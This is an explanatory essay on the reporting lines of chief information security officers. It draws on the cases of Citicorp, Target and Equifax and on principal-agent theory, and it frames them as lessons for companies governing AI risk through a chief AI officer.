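# The Chief Cybersecurity Officer as a Model for Overseeing AI Risk in Companies

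## What a chief cybersecurity officer does and whom the officer can report to

A chief cybersecurity officer, usually called a chief information security officer (CISO), is the executive in charge of protecting a company's computer systems and data from attack. Steve Katz, by most accounts the first CISO, took up the post at the bank Citicorp in 1995, as Vasquez recounts in *From Humble Beginnings* (2024). Companies still disagree over whether the CISO should report to the head of IT, the chief executive or someone else. There is now the same disagreement over the chief AI officer (CAIO), an executive whom some organisations have made responsible for their use of AI, often for both promoting it and governing its risks. The questions are whether such an officer's place in the company changes how well the company handles risk, and how far the experience with CISOs can guide companies that use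 AI or build the most advanced models.

### The job and the people around it

Companies use different titles for much the same work. ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework* (2022), a catalogue of security jobs from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists "head of information security", "information security manager" and "cybersecurity programme director" as other names for the CISO. ENISA also treats the "chief ICT security officer" in the EU's classification of occupations as an exact match. "Chief security officer" can mean a wider role. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025), a guide from a security advisory firm, uses the title for a CISO who has also taken on the security of buildings and the planning that keeps a business running through a disruption.

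The CISO writes the company's security strategy and policies, builds and runs its defences, leads the response when an attack succeeds, and reports on this work to senior management and the board. At a large company this is a big operation. JPMorgan Chase (2024) describes a CISO whose organisation runs the bank's security operations centres around the world, watches for weaknesses at its suppliers, trains every employee, stages mock attacks, and sets the requirements for restoring systems after an outage.

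ENISA's list of the CISO's duties includes negotiating the security budget with senior management and making sure that senior management approves the company's security risks. The CISO therefore has to ask for money, and senior management decides how much risk is acceptable.

The chief information security officer (CISO) can report to any of several executives. The chief executive officer (CEO) runs the company and answers to the board of directors, which often delegates detailed cybersecurity work to a committee, such as the audit committee. The chief information officer (CIO) builds and runs the company's IT. The chief technology officer (CTO) advises on which technologies the company should adopt or develop next. The chief risk officer (CRO), a post most common in banks, oversees all of the company's risks, from bad loans to fraud. The general counsel, or chief legal officer, handles legal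 matters, including dealing with regulators and lawsuits after a breach. The CISO may also report to the chief financial officer (CFO) or chief operating officer (COO).

The CIO and the CISO are the two roles most easily confused. Ginovsky's *Making room for CISOs* quotes a handbook by US bank examiners that makes the CIO accountable for developing and carrying out the IT strategy, and the CISO accountable for overseeing and reporting on information security risk across the whole institution.

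### Where the officer can sit

A reporting line is the formal link to the superior who sets an executive's goals, budget and pay. The CIO is the most obvious superior for a CISO, since much of the CISO's work is on systems that the CIO runs. Reporting to the CIO also has a practical benefit. IANS points out that IT departments are used to large budgets and long projects and have the staff to manage both, while a legal department, or a separate CISO's office under the CEO, would have to build that capacity.

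The drawback of reporting to the CIO is a conflict of priorities. TechTarget's *Ideal CISO reporting structure is to high-level business leaders* describes how the CIO has to deliver services on time, the CISO may want to delay them, and a CIO who is the CISO's boss can veto the CISO's actions and agenda. Staff outside IT may also conclude that security is a matter for technicians, although much of it involves paper records or employees whom a caller can trick into giving away a password. A CISO who reports to a CTO is in much the same position when the CTO has a deadline to meet.

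A CISO who reports to the COO usually has authority parallel to the CIO's. Under a CRO, the company can consider the CISO's concerns together with its other risks. TechTarget approves of this arrangement only if the company already has a mature risk programme and the CRO reports to the CEO, because otherwise the CISO's boss would be inexperienced or far from the CEO. It is more critical of reporting to the CFO, which it takes as a sign that the company sees security as a cost and does it to satisfy auditors. That may be true of some companies, but a reporting line is weak evidence of motive. Reporting to the CEO gives the officer the most visible support. IANS holds that no single arrangement is right, and that history, personalities and regulation all shape the choice.

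Companies can keep the CISO's main reporting line and add a dotted line, which is a secondary duty to inform or consult someone other than a direct superior. If a CISO who reports to the CIO has a dotted line to the CRO, the CRO sees the security reports and can ask difficult questions about them, but the CIO still sets the CISO's goals and pay.

Board access is the right to report to the board of directors without a superior's permission or editing. A CISO can hold a fairly low position and still report regularly to directors, as Disney's *Cybersecurity* (2025) shows. The company's CISO reports to a chief information and data officer, who reports to the CFO, one step below the CEO. But the CISO also reports to the board's audit committee at least once a year. At JPMorgan Chase, the CISO reports to the CIO, and both update the board.

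A CISO who presents to the board still lacks real access to it if a superior rewrites the slides beforehand, and neither company's description makes clear whether that happens. IANS advises CISOs to avoid superiors who insist on approving every message. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks in many countries, goes further and says that a bank's chief risk officer should have unrestricted access to the board or its risk committee, and should be able to meet them without executive directors present.

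### Four things that "reporting to the CEO" runs together

TechTarget argues that a company big enough to have a CISO should have that person report to the top. This advice combines rank, independence, authority and access to information, and an officer can have any of these without the others. The Basel Committee asks for each of these separately when it sets out what a bank's CRO needs.

The officer's rank, or level in the hierarchy, affects which meetings the officer attends and how quickly other executives return the officer's calls. Moving from the CIO's department to the CEO's team raises the officer's rank almost by definition.

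An officer who checks someone's decisions is independent of that person if that person does not direct, pay or dismiss the officer. A CISO who reports to the CEO is therefore independent of the CIO, which helps when the CIO wants to skip a security measure. But the CISO is not independent when the CEO wants to skip the same measure to meet a launch date promised to investors. To address this problem in banks, the Basel Committee recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal and review the CRO's performance, pay and budget. The Committee also says that a bank that removes its CRO should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, and that the CRO should not run any business that earns revenue or hold a second executive post such as CFO.

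Authority is power over budget, staff or release decisions. An officer can be senior, and safe from dismissal, and still have nothing more than the right to object. Authority also comes in different forms, and the Basel guidelines contain a useful example. Some banks put the CRO on the committee that approves large loans. The CRO learns a good deal there, but may later have to criticise a loan that he or she voted for. Some banks have therefore found it better to give the CRO a veto only. A CRO with a veto can stop a loan and never has to sign in favour of one, so there is less of a past decision to defend. (The difference is thinner than it looks, because choosing not to use a veto is also a decision.)

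Access to information means being able to see what the officer has to judge, such as the systems, the test results and the plans for next quarter. It differs from board access, which concerns what the officer may report upward. A promotion can reduce access to information. A security chief who works among the engineers may hear about a risky change while it is still being planned, but after moving to the executive floor may not hear about it until the launch meeting. Formal rights to documents make up for some of that loss if the officer knows which documents to request.

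JPMorgan Chase's CISO shows that rank, independence, authority and access don't always go together. The officer is not independent of the CIO, but has a large staff, direct charge of the defences and a close view of the technology. If the CISO moved to the CEO's team and the operations centres stayed with the CIO, the officer would gain rank and independence but lose authority and access. It is not obvious whether this would make the bank safer.

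### Who owns a risk and who checks it

How much authority an officer should have depends on whether the officer owns risks or oversees them. A risk owner is the manager who makes the decisions that create or reduce a risk and is accountable for them. A risk overseer checks and challenges risk owners but does not make decisions for them.

Suppose a retailer plans to release a new shopping app on Monday, and on Thursday a tester finds a flaw that would let one customer read another's orders and home address. The head of the app business owns this risk and can delay the launch, release the app with the faulty feature switched off, or release it as it is and repair it later. The CISO, as overseer, explains how easily an attacker could find the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether the proposed repair would work. If the manager wants to launch anyway and the danger exceeds what the board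 has agreed to tolerate, the CISO escalates the matter. The CISO does not make the choice. According to IANS, business leaders outside IT and security should decide whether to accept, reduce or transfer a risk.

This division makes sense because the head of the app business gains from an early launch and should therefore be held responsible for a bad one. If the CISO decided, that manager could push for a Monday launch without personal risk, then blame the security team for any delay or breach.

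Banks and many other companies build the division into a scheme called the three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee's version, the first line is the business units, which take risks and manage them day to day. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which are independent of the business units and measure, monitor and report risk across the company. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of the other two and gives the board an opinion on whether the whole arrangement works. At the retailer, internal audit would check some months later whether the team recorded the flaw, whether the manager who accepted the risk had the power to do so, and whether the repair arrived by the promised date. Under the Basel Committee's stricter rule for banks, a bank that lacks adequate processes for managing a new product's risks should delay the product until it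 has them.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, maintains the best-known general version, now called the Three Lines Model. Its 2020 text was looser than Basel's and allowed companies to blend the work of business units and risk functions. In that text, the IIA conceded that risk functions are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. A revised text replaced it in July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the revision as keeping the core structure and expecting risk functions to be separate enough within the organisation to spot emerging risks.

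Not everyone finds the scheme useful. The governance writer Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the new definition of a risk function is so broad that it also fits finance and quality assurance, and he doubts that it would change any decision a board makes. IANS's *How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2025) says that some companies misapply the scheme by relabeling what they already do without changing anything, while others create distrust, so that business units come to think the risk function is trying to catch them making mistakes.

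### Why a CISO often sits in two lines

The CISO fits poorly into this scheme because the job spans the first and second lines. The IIA's *Assessing Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide for auditors, places the CISO in the first line with the CIO and CTO, as someone who implements the security strategy and enforces the rules. The guide lists designing security policies, assessing cyber risks and monitoring incidents as typical second-line work, but CISOs do all of these as well. A TechTarget explainer places the information security officer in the second line.

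US bank examiners have also tended to favour the second line. In the handbook passage that Ginovsky quotes, they say the CISO should manage risk across the whole bank rather than work as another member of the IT department. In separate guidance, they call for a security officer who is independent of the IT operations staff and reports directly to the board or senior management, according to JD Supra's *FFIEC Offers Guidance on Information Security Exams*.

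In practice the two kinds of work tend to merge. *The Three Lines Model in Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management* (Bongiovanni, Slapničar and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 interviews at five multibillion-dollar organisations. Only one, a bank, separated the people who ran security controls from those who monitored them. The others combined the roles so they could respond faster as threats and jobs changed. One security manager thought that by the time a question had passed through the lines, it was too late to act. The researchers accept that combining the roles can suit some organisations. They also found that executives and directors knew far less than the specialists and often relied heavily on a single person. Five organisations are too few to show which arrangement is better at keeping attackers out.

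The retailer's case shows the drawback of blending. Suppose the flaw is in the login system, which the CISO's own staff built and run. The CISO then has to judge how serious their own mistake is. Reporting to the CEO instead of the CIO doesn't remove this conflict, because the CIO didn't cause it.

JPMorgan Chase splits the work between two groups. The CISO reports to the CIO and runs the defences, while an independent risk function assesses and challenges what the CISO's organisation does. This gives the bank a check on security without moving the CISO, but it has to pay for a second group that understands security well enough to challenge the first. Smaller companies may not be able to staff even the first group. According to the IIA, companies too small to have a CISO or CIO commonly use a council of business and IT managers who share the job.

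## How the role was created after break-ins, from Citicorp to Equifax

Banks had security departments before they had CISOs. Katz set one up in 1984 at Morgan Guaranty, now part of JPMorgan Chase, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, an article based on an interview with him. He was senior enough to brief the board on computer viruses. The directors knew little about the subject, so he asked them to picture a trader whose screen was turning sixes into nines, and they approved $400,000 for antivirus software. In 1995, Citicorp added an executive post with its own title because thieves had got into its payment system. Other companies later created or strengthened the post after break-ins, but they put it in different parts of the organization.

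### Citicorp

The thieves got in through a development centre where Citicorp's engineers worked on the software for its international funds transfer system, which corporate customers used to move money between accounts. According to a Security Current profile that draws partly on an interview with Katz, the engineers had made the mistake of using real customer data and real files of user names and passwords. The intruders found these and went on to the transfer system. An account clerk raised the alarm after noticing transactions on a printout that did not look like those of the clerk's customers. By then the bank had lost $400,000. About $10 million more had been wired out, but the bank did not lose it because the people who came to collect it were arrested.

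The board told the CEO, John Reed, to find a security executive and make sure nothing similar happened again. Katz, who was still at Morgan Guaranty, went to the first meeting mainly to learn what had gone wrong at Citicorp so he could prevent it at his own bank. He took the job a few months later.

The accounts differ slightly on dates. SecurityWeek dates the discovery of the theft to June 1994 and the appointment to 1995. Morgan (2020), in *Backstory Of The World's First Chief Information Security Officer*, dates the role to 1994 but says Katz held it from 1995 to 2001. An obituary by ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, says the recruiter called Katz in early 1995 and quotes him as saying that nobody had used the title before. Most likely, the theft and perhaps the board's decision date from 1994, and the appointment from 1995. Most of this rests on what Katz remembered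 decades later, but the title does appear in a record from the time, Katz (1997), *1997 Congressional Hearings*, where he introduces himself to a House subcommittee as Citibank's Chief Information Security Officer.

Although the board was behind Katz's appointment, he does not seem to have reported to the board or to Reed. Security Current's profile says he reported to the CTO, who reported to the CEO. The profile does not quote Katz on this, which makes it weaker evidence, but the other interviews are consistent with it. Morgan refers to Katz's "new bosses", whom the CEO and board had picked to repair the bank's defences, so there was probably at least one layer between Katz and the CEO. SecurityWeek says that the business recruited him, "not the CIO", but someone hired on the directors' orders can still be placed in the technology department. The first CISO therefore probably worked under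 the head of technology, an arrangement that many of his successors have tried to leave.

Katz still had a great deal of authority. His bosses told him he had a "blank check" to build the best security department in the world, and he built one of about 600 full-time and part-time staff. He placed security officers inside the bank's business units, where they learned the business first and security second. Reed appeared in the department's first training video. The theft became public within about a month of Katz's arrival, and Katz visited Citicorp's 20 largest customers to explain what had happened and what the bank would do about it. According to SecurityWeek, none of them left.

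These results are weak evidence for putting a CISO under a CTO. Katz started with the board's attention, the CEO's public support and a budget that nobody wanted to question, because the break-in was about to embarrass the bank. A CISO who takes over the same post in a quiet year has the same superior but few of these advantages.

Katz came to prefer a different arrangement. He told SecurityWeek that the CISO should report to the CRO, if not to the CEO, because a CIO who is the CISO's boss can win an argument by firing the CISO. The article tells a story, which it warns may be apocryphal, about a CIO who threatened to fire Katz when he objected to a new system. Katz replied that he would speak to the board first, and that the CIO would have to explain to the directors why he had refused the advice. If the story is true, Katz's access to the board protected him from a bad reporting line. In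 his 1997 testimony, he likewise focused on boards, asking that they discuss security routinely but not that security officers report to someone else.

### Target and Neiman Marcus

The retailer Target hired its first CISO in 2014, after criminals installed malware on its tills in autumn 2013. *The Chief Information Security Officer* (Karanja and Rosso, 2017) reports that the thieves stole data from over 40 million payment cards and personal details of 70 million customers, and that Target spent $148 million dealing with the breach. Target's CIO and CEO resigned.

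Target had its new officer, Brad Maiorino, report to its CIO. Security specialists had welcomed the hire, but this reporting line caused disagreement. *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), an article in CSO, a trade magazine for security executives, describes the dispute among three contributors to a newsletter from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Stephen Northcutt and Shawn Henry thought that reporting to the CIO would make the CISO less effective. John Pescatore answered that there was "zero real-world correlation" between that reporting line and better or worse security, and that what mattered was how well the CISO and the boss worked together.

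The article supported Northcutt and Henry's view with a 2014 survey of more than 9,000 respondents by the accounting firm PwC and two magazines. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the CEO. The previous year's results also favoured reporting to the CEO. If the respondents measured their losses properly, this is enough to reject Pescatore's claim of no correlation at all. But the article compares the two groups without adjusting for size or industry. A large company with a big IT department may be more likely to have its CISO report to the CIO, and it also has more to lose in an attack. The survey therefore does not establish whether moving Maiorino would have saved Target any money.

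Neiman Marcus, a luxury retailer, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Hackers used malicious software on its payment terminals to steal the details of 350,000 cards, and the company then hired its first CISO. Karanja and Rosso mention that Neiman Marcus went from a $40 million profit to a $68 million loss that year, but the breach costs it reported, such as lawyers, investigators and credit monitoring, came to $4.1 million. The breach may also have driven shoppers away, but the lost sales would have to have been very large to explain the rest of the decline.

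A company that already had a security department could respond to a break-in by promising to spend money on security instead of creating the role. Katz had set up security at JPMorgan's predecessor three decades before hackers took the contact details of 76 million households and 8 million small businesses from the bank. After the break-in, JPMorgan promised to spend $250 million on security.

Karanja and Rosso looked more broadly at companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. Most hired from outside. CISOs in newly created posts tended to report to the CEO, while those who replaced an earlier CISO tended to report to the CIO. Target was an exception because it put its newly created post in IT.

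The two groups consist of different companies, so the pattern could have either of two causes. Companies may put a new CISO near the top while they are frightened, then let the post slip back into IT once they have calmed down. Or the difference may reflect when the post was created. Companies that were replacing a CISO by 2010 had created the post earlier, when putting it in the technology department may have been normal, as it apparently was at Citicorp.

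### The unpatched system at Equifax

Equifax is one of the three largest US credit bureaus, which collect records of people's loans and payments. In 2017 hackers stole personal data it held on 148 million people, nearly half the US population. Its CISO, whose title was chief security officer, reported to the chief legal officer rather than the CIO.

The breach began with a flaw in Apache Struts, widely used software for web applications. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, describes how the company handled the warning. The US government's computer emergency team alerted Equifax on 8 March 2017. Equifax's policy gave the IT department 48 hours to install a software fix for a flaw this serious. The next day an internal alert went to more than 400 employees. The developer who knew that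 Equifax used Struts was not on the mailing list, and the developer's manager, who was, did not forward the message.

Equifax also scanned its network for vulnerable copies of Struts, but the scans found none. The company had no complete inventory of its systems, so nobody could check the result against a list of where Struts was supposed to be running. On 13 May hackers used the Struts flaw to enter the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. From there they reached other databases, helped by user names and passwords that employees had saved unencrypted in a shared folder.

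Equifax did not notice the attack for 78 days. It could not inspect traffic on its disputes website because a digital certificate, a file used to encrypt connections, had expired. The Senate report says the certificate expired in November 2016, eight months before it was replaced, while House investigators say it had been out of date for 19 months. Staff installed a new certificate on the night of 29 July 2017 and almost immediately saw suspicious traffic. The CEO learned of the attack two days later, and the public learned of it on 7 September.

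### How the CISO came to be in the legal department

The House Oversight Committee investigated the Equifax breach for 14 months, reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and took transcribed interviews from three former Equifax employees. The committee's Republican majority issued the staff report. In *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach* (2018), the committee's Democrats complained that the majority had left out their proposals for preventing breaches, and they issued their own report calling for stronger laws.

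In the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the majority calls the breach "entirely preventable" and partly blames Equifax's management structure. The company had no clear lines of authority in IT, which left a gap between the people who developed IT policy and those who had to carry it out.

The gap began with a personal quarrel, not a decision that the CISO should be independent. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, quotes an analysis of the House report by Lance Spitzner of the SANS Institute. About ten years earlier, Equifax's CISO had reported to the CIO, but the two could not get along, so the company moved the CISO into the legal department. After both left, Equifax appointed a new CIO, David Webb, and a new CISO, Susan Mauldin, but kept the arrangement.

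This split explains some of what went wrong in 2017. The IT department installed patches and told the security team when it had finished, an arrangement the company's internal auditors called an "honor system". The security team then scanned the system, and if the scan showed no flaw, it assumed that the patch had worked or that there had been no flaw. It therefore couldn't tell whether a scan had missed Struts or the network didn't contain it. The auditors had criticised this process in 2015, when they also found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities that were at least 90 days overdue for repair, but they never did a formal follow-up.

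Equifax's monthly meetings on new threats covered the Struts flaw in March and April, but the leaders of IT and security did not regularly attend. The CIO, whose department had to install the patch, told Senate investigators that he never heard about the flaw. He described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him.

Equifax's CISO therefore had the independence from the CIO that many CISOs want. But she had no authority over the people who installed patches, and her team lacked the information to tell whether they had installed them. Probably nobody below the CEO was in charge of both security and IT. This counts against the simple advice to take security out of IT, since Equifax had done that and the separation seems to have helped the hackers.

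### How much the reporting line explains

Spitzner thinks the ultimate reason Equifax left the system unpatched and took two months to find the hackers was that its CISO reported to the chief legal officer instead of the CIO.

This claim is too strong. Under any reporting structure, an alert can fail to reach the people who need it if the mailing list is outdated and a manager does not forward the email. The 2015 audit had already recorded that the inventory was missing, and a CISO inside IT would have needed it just as much. It is also unclear whether this CIO would have been a better boss for security. If the CISO had reported to him, he would presumably have heard about Struts at one of their regular meetings, but he might then have delegated it to someone six levels below him.

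The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed current and former IT and security staff at Equifax, and most of them considered the security team's response appropriate. One former manager called it "not only defensible but justifiable". Another, who had run the team that tracked threats, admitted that "security wasn't first" before the breach. The chief executive, who joined in April 2018, after the breach, told the Senate he understood that the earlier security programme was well funded and well staffed. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But he and the House committee could both be right, because money and staff would not have closed the gap that the committee described.

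KrebsOnSecurity quotes Spitzner at length but draws a different lesson from Equifax. It calls the company "Exhibit A" for the danger of the usual corporate arrangement, in which security gives way when it slows the business down, and says that CISOs most commonly report to the CTO or CIO. It also quotes the security chief of the insurer Aon, who wants heads of security and heads of technology on an equal footing. Equifax is an odd example of this reporting structure, because its CISO did not report to the CIO.

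The two lessons can be partly reconciled. Equifax's CISO was separate from IT and also a step below the top, and either could have caused the harm. Putting the CISO under the CIO would address the separation, while putting the CISO under the CEO, with the same standing as the CIO, would address the low rank.

On 15 September 2017, eight days after disclosing its breach, Equifax (2017) announced that the CIO and the CISO were retiring. It appointed a vice president from the IT organisation as interim CISO, reporting directly to the new interim CIO. In February 2018, according to CyberScoop, it hired Jamil Farshchi, who had helped the retailer Home Depot respond to a breach. By the end of that year the CISO reported directly to the CEO, a change that Spitzner presents as a result of the failed split between security and IT. The CEO can now settle disputes between the two without the legal department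 handling them first, but this reporting line does not by itself ensure that the security team knows where Struts is running.

After the breach, Equifax also began listing a security executive on its corporate leadership page. This was still unusual 23 years after Katz's appointment. When KrebsOnSecurity checked the websites of the world's 100 most valuable companies in December 2018, about 5% listed a security chief among their leaders, while 73% listed a head of human resources.

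Farshchi became chief technology officer in 2024, according to his company biography, *Jamil Farshchi*. He was also CISO for a time, and Equifax's announcement of its security report for 2024 gives him both titles. This closed the gap between security and technology by putting one person in charge of both, but it left the CISO with no independence from the CTO. Equifax (2026) names a separate CISO, Jeremy Koppen, who joined in May 2025. According to Equifax's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a board committee hears directly from the CISO and the CTO, including in executive session, the part of a meeting that directors hold in private. In under ten years, Equifax has at different times placed its CISO under the chief legal officer, the CIO and the CEO, and combined the role with the CTO's.

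### What case histories can establish

Case histories are useful for showing how an arrangement fails. Without the Equifax investigations, few people would have guessed that a CISO could be too far from the CIO in the organization, or that a personality clash could affect a company's security ten years later. The investigators had documents and witnesses, and they traced the steps from the warning to the theft clearly enough that another company could check whether the same thing could happen to it.

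Investigations of breached companies cannot show how often putting the CISO under the CIO leads to a breach. Suppose that nine in ten companies use this reporting line and that it makes no difference to security. About nine in ten breached companies will then use it too, and someone who studies only those companies will think it is dangerous. Measuring frequency also requires counting the companies that were not breached, which congressional committees rarely investigate.

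The Senate investigators compared Equifax with its two largest competitors, TransUnion and Experian, which received the same public warning about Struts. TransUnion began patching within days. Experian hired a security firm to search for the flaw and took the affected server offline. Both companies had an inventory of their systems, scanned more often than Equifax did, and used software to verify that patches were installed. The investigators attribute the difference to these practices and not to the CISO's place in each company's hierarchy. KrebsOnSecurity suggests that neither competitor listed a security executive among its leaders even in late 2018, so a prominent CISO was probably not the reason they were better protected.

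Equifax's competitors were better prepared, but they may also have been luckier. They too lacked written policies for tracking when certificates expired, and there is no sign that hackers tried to use the Struts flaw against them.

Because companies often appoint a CISO after a breach, it is also hard to judge whether having one helps prevent breaches. Target and Neiman Marcus had no CISO when they were hacked and appointed one afterwards. Anyone who looked at the two companies a year later, without checking the order of events, would associate having a CISO with serious breaches. They would likewise associate Equifax's breach with having the CISO report to the CEO, although Equifax adopted that arrangement after the breach.

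A single case also cannot show what would have happened under another structure. Equifax has changed its CISO's position several times since 2017, but by its own account it has also spent over $1.5 billion rebuilding its technology and security. If the company is safer now, the new reporting line may be part of the reason, but we cannot tell how much it helped from Equifax alone.

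## Arguments for and against taking security out of the IT department

Case histories don't settle whether a CISO should work in the IT department, so people on both sides also argue from what each executive knows and wants. Supporters of moving the CISO out of IT think that a CIO has reasons to limit security spending and withhold bad news. Opponents think that a CISO outside IT learns of problems too late and has trouble getting anyone to fix them, and both sides may be right about the same company.

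### The conflict of interest

The case for separation rests on agency theory, the study of what happens when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) whose interests differ. Burch, Burch and McGarry (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risk Management Governance*, apply it to security. A principal cannot watch everything an agent does, so the agent can take hidden actions that benefit only the agent. In a company, the CEO is the board's agent, the CIO is the CEO's, and a CISO in the IT department is the CIO's. Burch and colleagues argue that each layer adds a person who may misunderstand the company's interests or put their own first. They suggest having the CISO report directly to the CEO, which would remove a layer.

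The hidden actions a CIO is likely to take depend on what the company rewards. Companies usually reward CIOs for delivering new systems on time, keeping systems running and holding down costs, and security conflicts with all three. A security review can delay a launch, installing a patch can mean shutting a system down for the night, and security tools and staff cost money. In CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), Zach Lewis, the CISO of a health sciences university in St. Louis, imagines a CIO who refuses a patch "because it would impact my bonus".

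The company could pay the CIO for security too, but security is hard to measure, since a year without a breach may reflect good defences or good luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of a person's tasks. In a simple version of its model, the worker earns β + α × (measured output), where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus rate, and decides how to divide their effort between tasks. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task but raises pay only on the measured one, so the higher α is, the more attention the worker moves to that task. A teacher with a bonus for test scores, for example, may drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity.

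CIOs are measured on delivery, so security gets neglected. Tying their pay to the number of security incidents would not help much, because they could then earn more by reporting fewer of them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find two remedies. The employer can weaken the bonus, in some cases paying only a fixed wage. Or it can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and keep strong bonuses only for the person whose work it can measure. Moving the CISO out of IT resembles the second remedy, because the CIO keeps the delivery bonus while someone whose pay does not depend on delivery looks after security. The two jobs still overlap, however. A CISO outside IT can check whether a server has the latest patch, but installing the patch interrupts the server, so whoever is responsible for uptime still has a reason to delay it.

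A CIO who manages the CISO can act on these incentives through the security budget and what the CEO hears. *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, by the research firm Forrester, cites the firm's surveys of security decision-makers. Where the security chief was in IT, 34% of respondents said that someone above them challenged their budget, compared with 25% where the chief reported to the CEO or the board. But 75% of those in IT said they easily got the funding they needed, compared with 83% of the others. The difference is small, and it may only mean that companies that care more about security both fund it better and give its chief a higher rank.

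The evidence that CIOs filter information about security risks is mostly anecdotal. A CISO at a financial company told an IBM blogger that the CIO withheld information from other executives when it would reflect badly on him or his staff. Filtering does not have to be dishonest. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed by CSO Online, thinks that a CIO whose job is to deliver will tend to reshape or play down risks to fit that job. The CISO may do some of the filtering too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?*, a breach investigator points out that challenging one's own manager is "more than a bit awkward".

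In 2015, a US House committee reported that when operations and security conflicted at the federal health department, "operational needs are prioritized and security concerns downplayed, delayed or ignored", according to Federal News Network. As evidence, it cited security audits in two parts of the department that operational concerns had left incomplete. The committee wanted to move the department's CISOs to the general counsel's office. Equifax had roughly the same arrangement when hackers broke into its systems in 2017.

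Federal CISOs' views are useful here because the law has each agency's CIO appoint a CISO to carry out the CIO's own security duties. *Federal Chief Information Security Officers*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, includes a survey of 24 of them. Eighteen said that competing priorities between operations and security challenged their authority to a large or moderate extent. Only ten said the same of their place in the hierarchy, and nine said that their place was no challenge. Most of these officers therefore experienced the conflict, but many did not attribute it to their place in the hierarchy. Some may have been reluctant to criticise their boss's position, and others may have got on well with the CIO.

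### What a CISO loses by leaving IT

The main argument for keeping the CISO in IT is coordination. CSO Online's *The endless CISO reporting line debate* (2026), by a contributor who has written about the question since 2015, makes this argument most fully. Security now depends on how engineers design systems, use cloud services and release software, so a department that oversees IT from a distance cannot manage security well. A CISO who works alongside the engineers can object to a design while it is still easy to change.

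The contributor also calls the conflict of interest a myth, or at least 20 years out of date, because the concern made sense only when security teams mostly audited IT. This doesn't follow. If security has become part of building technology, the CISO has more reason to be near the builders, but a CIO with a delivery bonus still gains by postponing a patch. Perhaps many modern CIOs do see security as part of technology strategy, as the contributor says any of them "should", but the argument for separation concerns those who don't.

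In *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, Gao (2023) expects misunderstandings with IT, delays in fixing systems and poorer access to data if a chief digital officer, the executive who leads a company's move to digital technology, reports to someone outside IT. A CISO could plausibly have the same problems. Gao still favours having CISOs report to someone outside IT, partly because such a boss is more likely to give them a "balanced" budget, one that weighs security against the company's other needs.

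How much the CISO would lose by leaving the IT department also depends on what the CIO runs. Andy Ellis, a former security chief at the internet company Akamai, points out in Kell (2024), *Why CISOs should report to the CEO—and not the CIO*, that a CIO may oversee only the company's internal IT, while the CISO has to protect all of its technology. At a software company, the customers' data may be in products that the CTO's engineers build. A CISO under the CIO is then already outside the department that runs the most important systems. Ellis would have the CISO report to the CEO or, failing that, to the CTO. Large organisations have a similar problem. In GAO's survey, nine of the 24 federal CISOs had large or moderate difficulty getting information from their agencies' component organisations, even though they worked under the CIO.

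Separation can also make it harder to get security problems fixed. When the CISO and the system administrators both report to the CIO, the CIO can settle an argument over a patch in one conversation. After a separation, the CISO has to persuade the CIO as an equal or take the matter to the CEO, who cannot rule on every patch. Flavio Villanustre, the CISO of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told CSO Online that a CIO's incentives to deliver new features can leave the CISO short of resources, but also that moving the CISO under the general counsel or CFO could damage cooperation with IT and "could backfire".

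Separation also duplicates work. Besides the budget and project staff that IANS mentions, the new department needs engineers who understand the company's systems well enough to check what IT tells them.

*The Role of the CISO and the Digital Security Landscape*, from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers, suggests where to divide the work. IT staff put most technical controls in place, which is a reason to keep security near them. The conflict arises when the same department also reports on how well the controls work. A company could therefore let IT run the defences and have a separate group check and report on them, as JPMorgan Chase does.

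Some people want the CISO to keep reporting to the CIO but have wider influence. Drew Martin, the CIO of the fast-food company Jack in the Box, argues for this in a CrowdStrike article. He has an interest in keeping security in his department, but CISOs who argue for reporting to the CEO are also arguing for their own promotion. Although CHIME represents health CIOs, it stayed neutral in 2016 when Congress considered a bill to take security away from the health department's CIO. Its chairman told a House committee that coordination mattered most.

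### Trust and authority

The CSO Online contributor, like John Pescatore in the dispute over Target's first CISO, considers trust between the CISO and the boss more important than the reporting line, and adds that no reporting line will help if the business does not care about security. Erwin (2026), the CISO of the cloud company Fastly, argues in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* that each team that helps manage a security risk should have authority that matches its responsibility. A small interview study that Karanja and Rosso cite gives this some support. The five CISOs in it struggled for credibility, partly because they seemed to lack power.

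These points are hard to dispute, but they give a company little to act on. A board can quickly change a reporting line, but it can't order a CIO and a CISO to trust each other. That trust also ends when one of them leaves, while the reporting line usually stays. The CSO Online contributor also accepts that the reporting line helps determine how much authority the CISO has.

### An invented example

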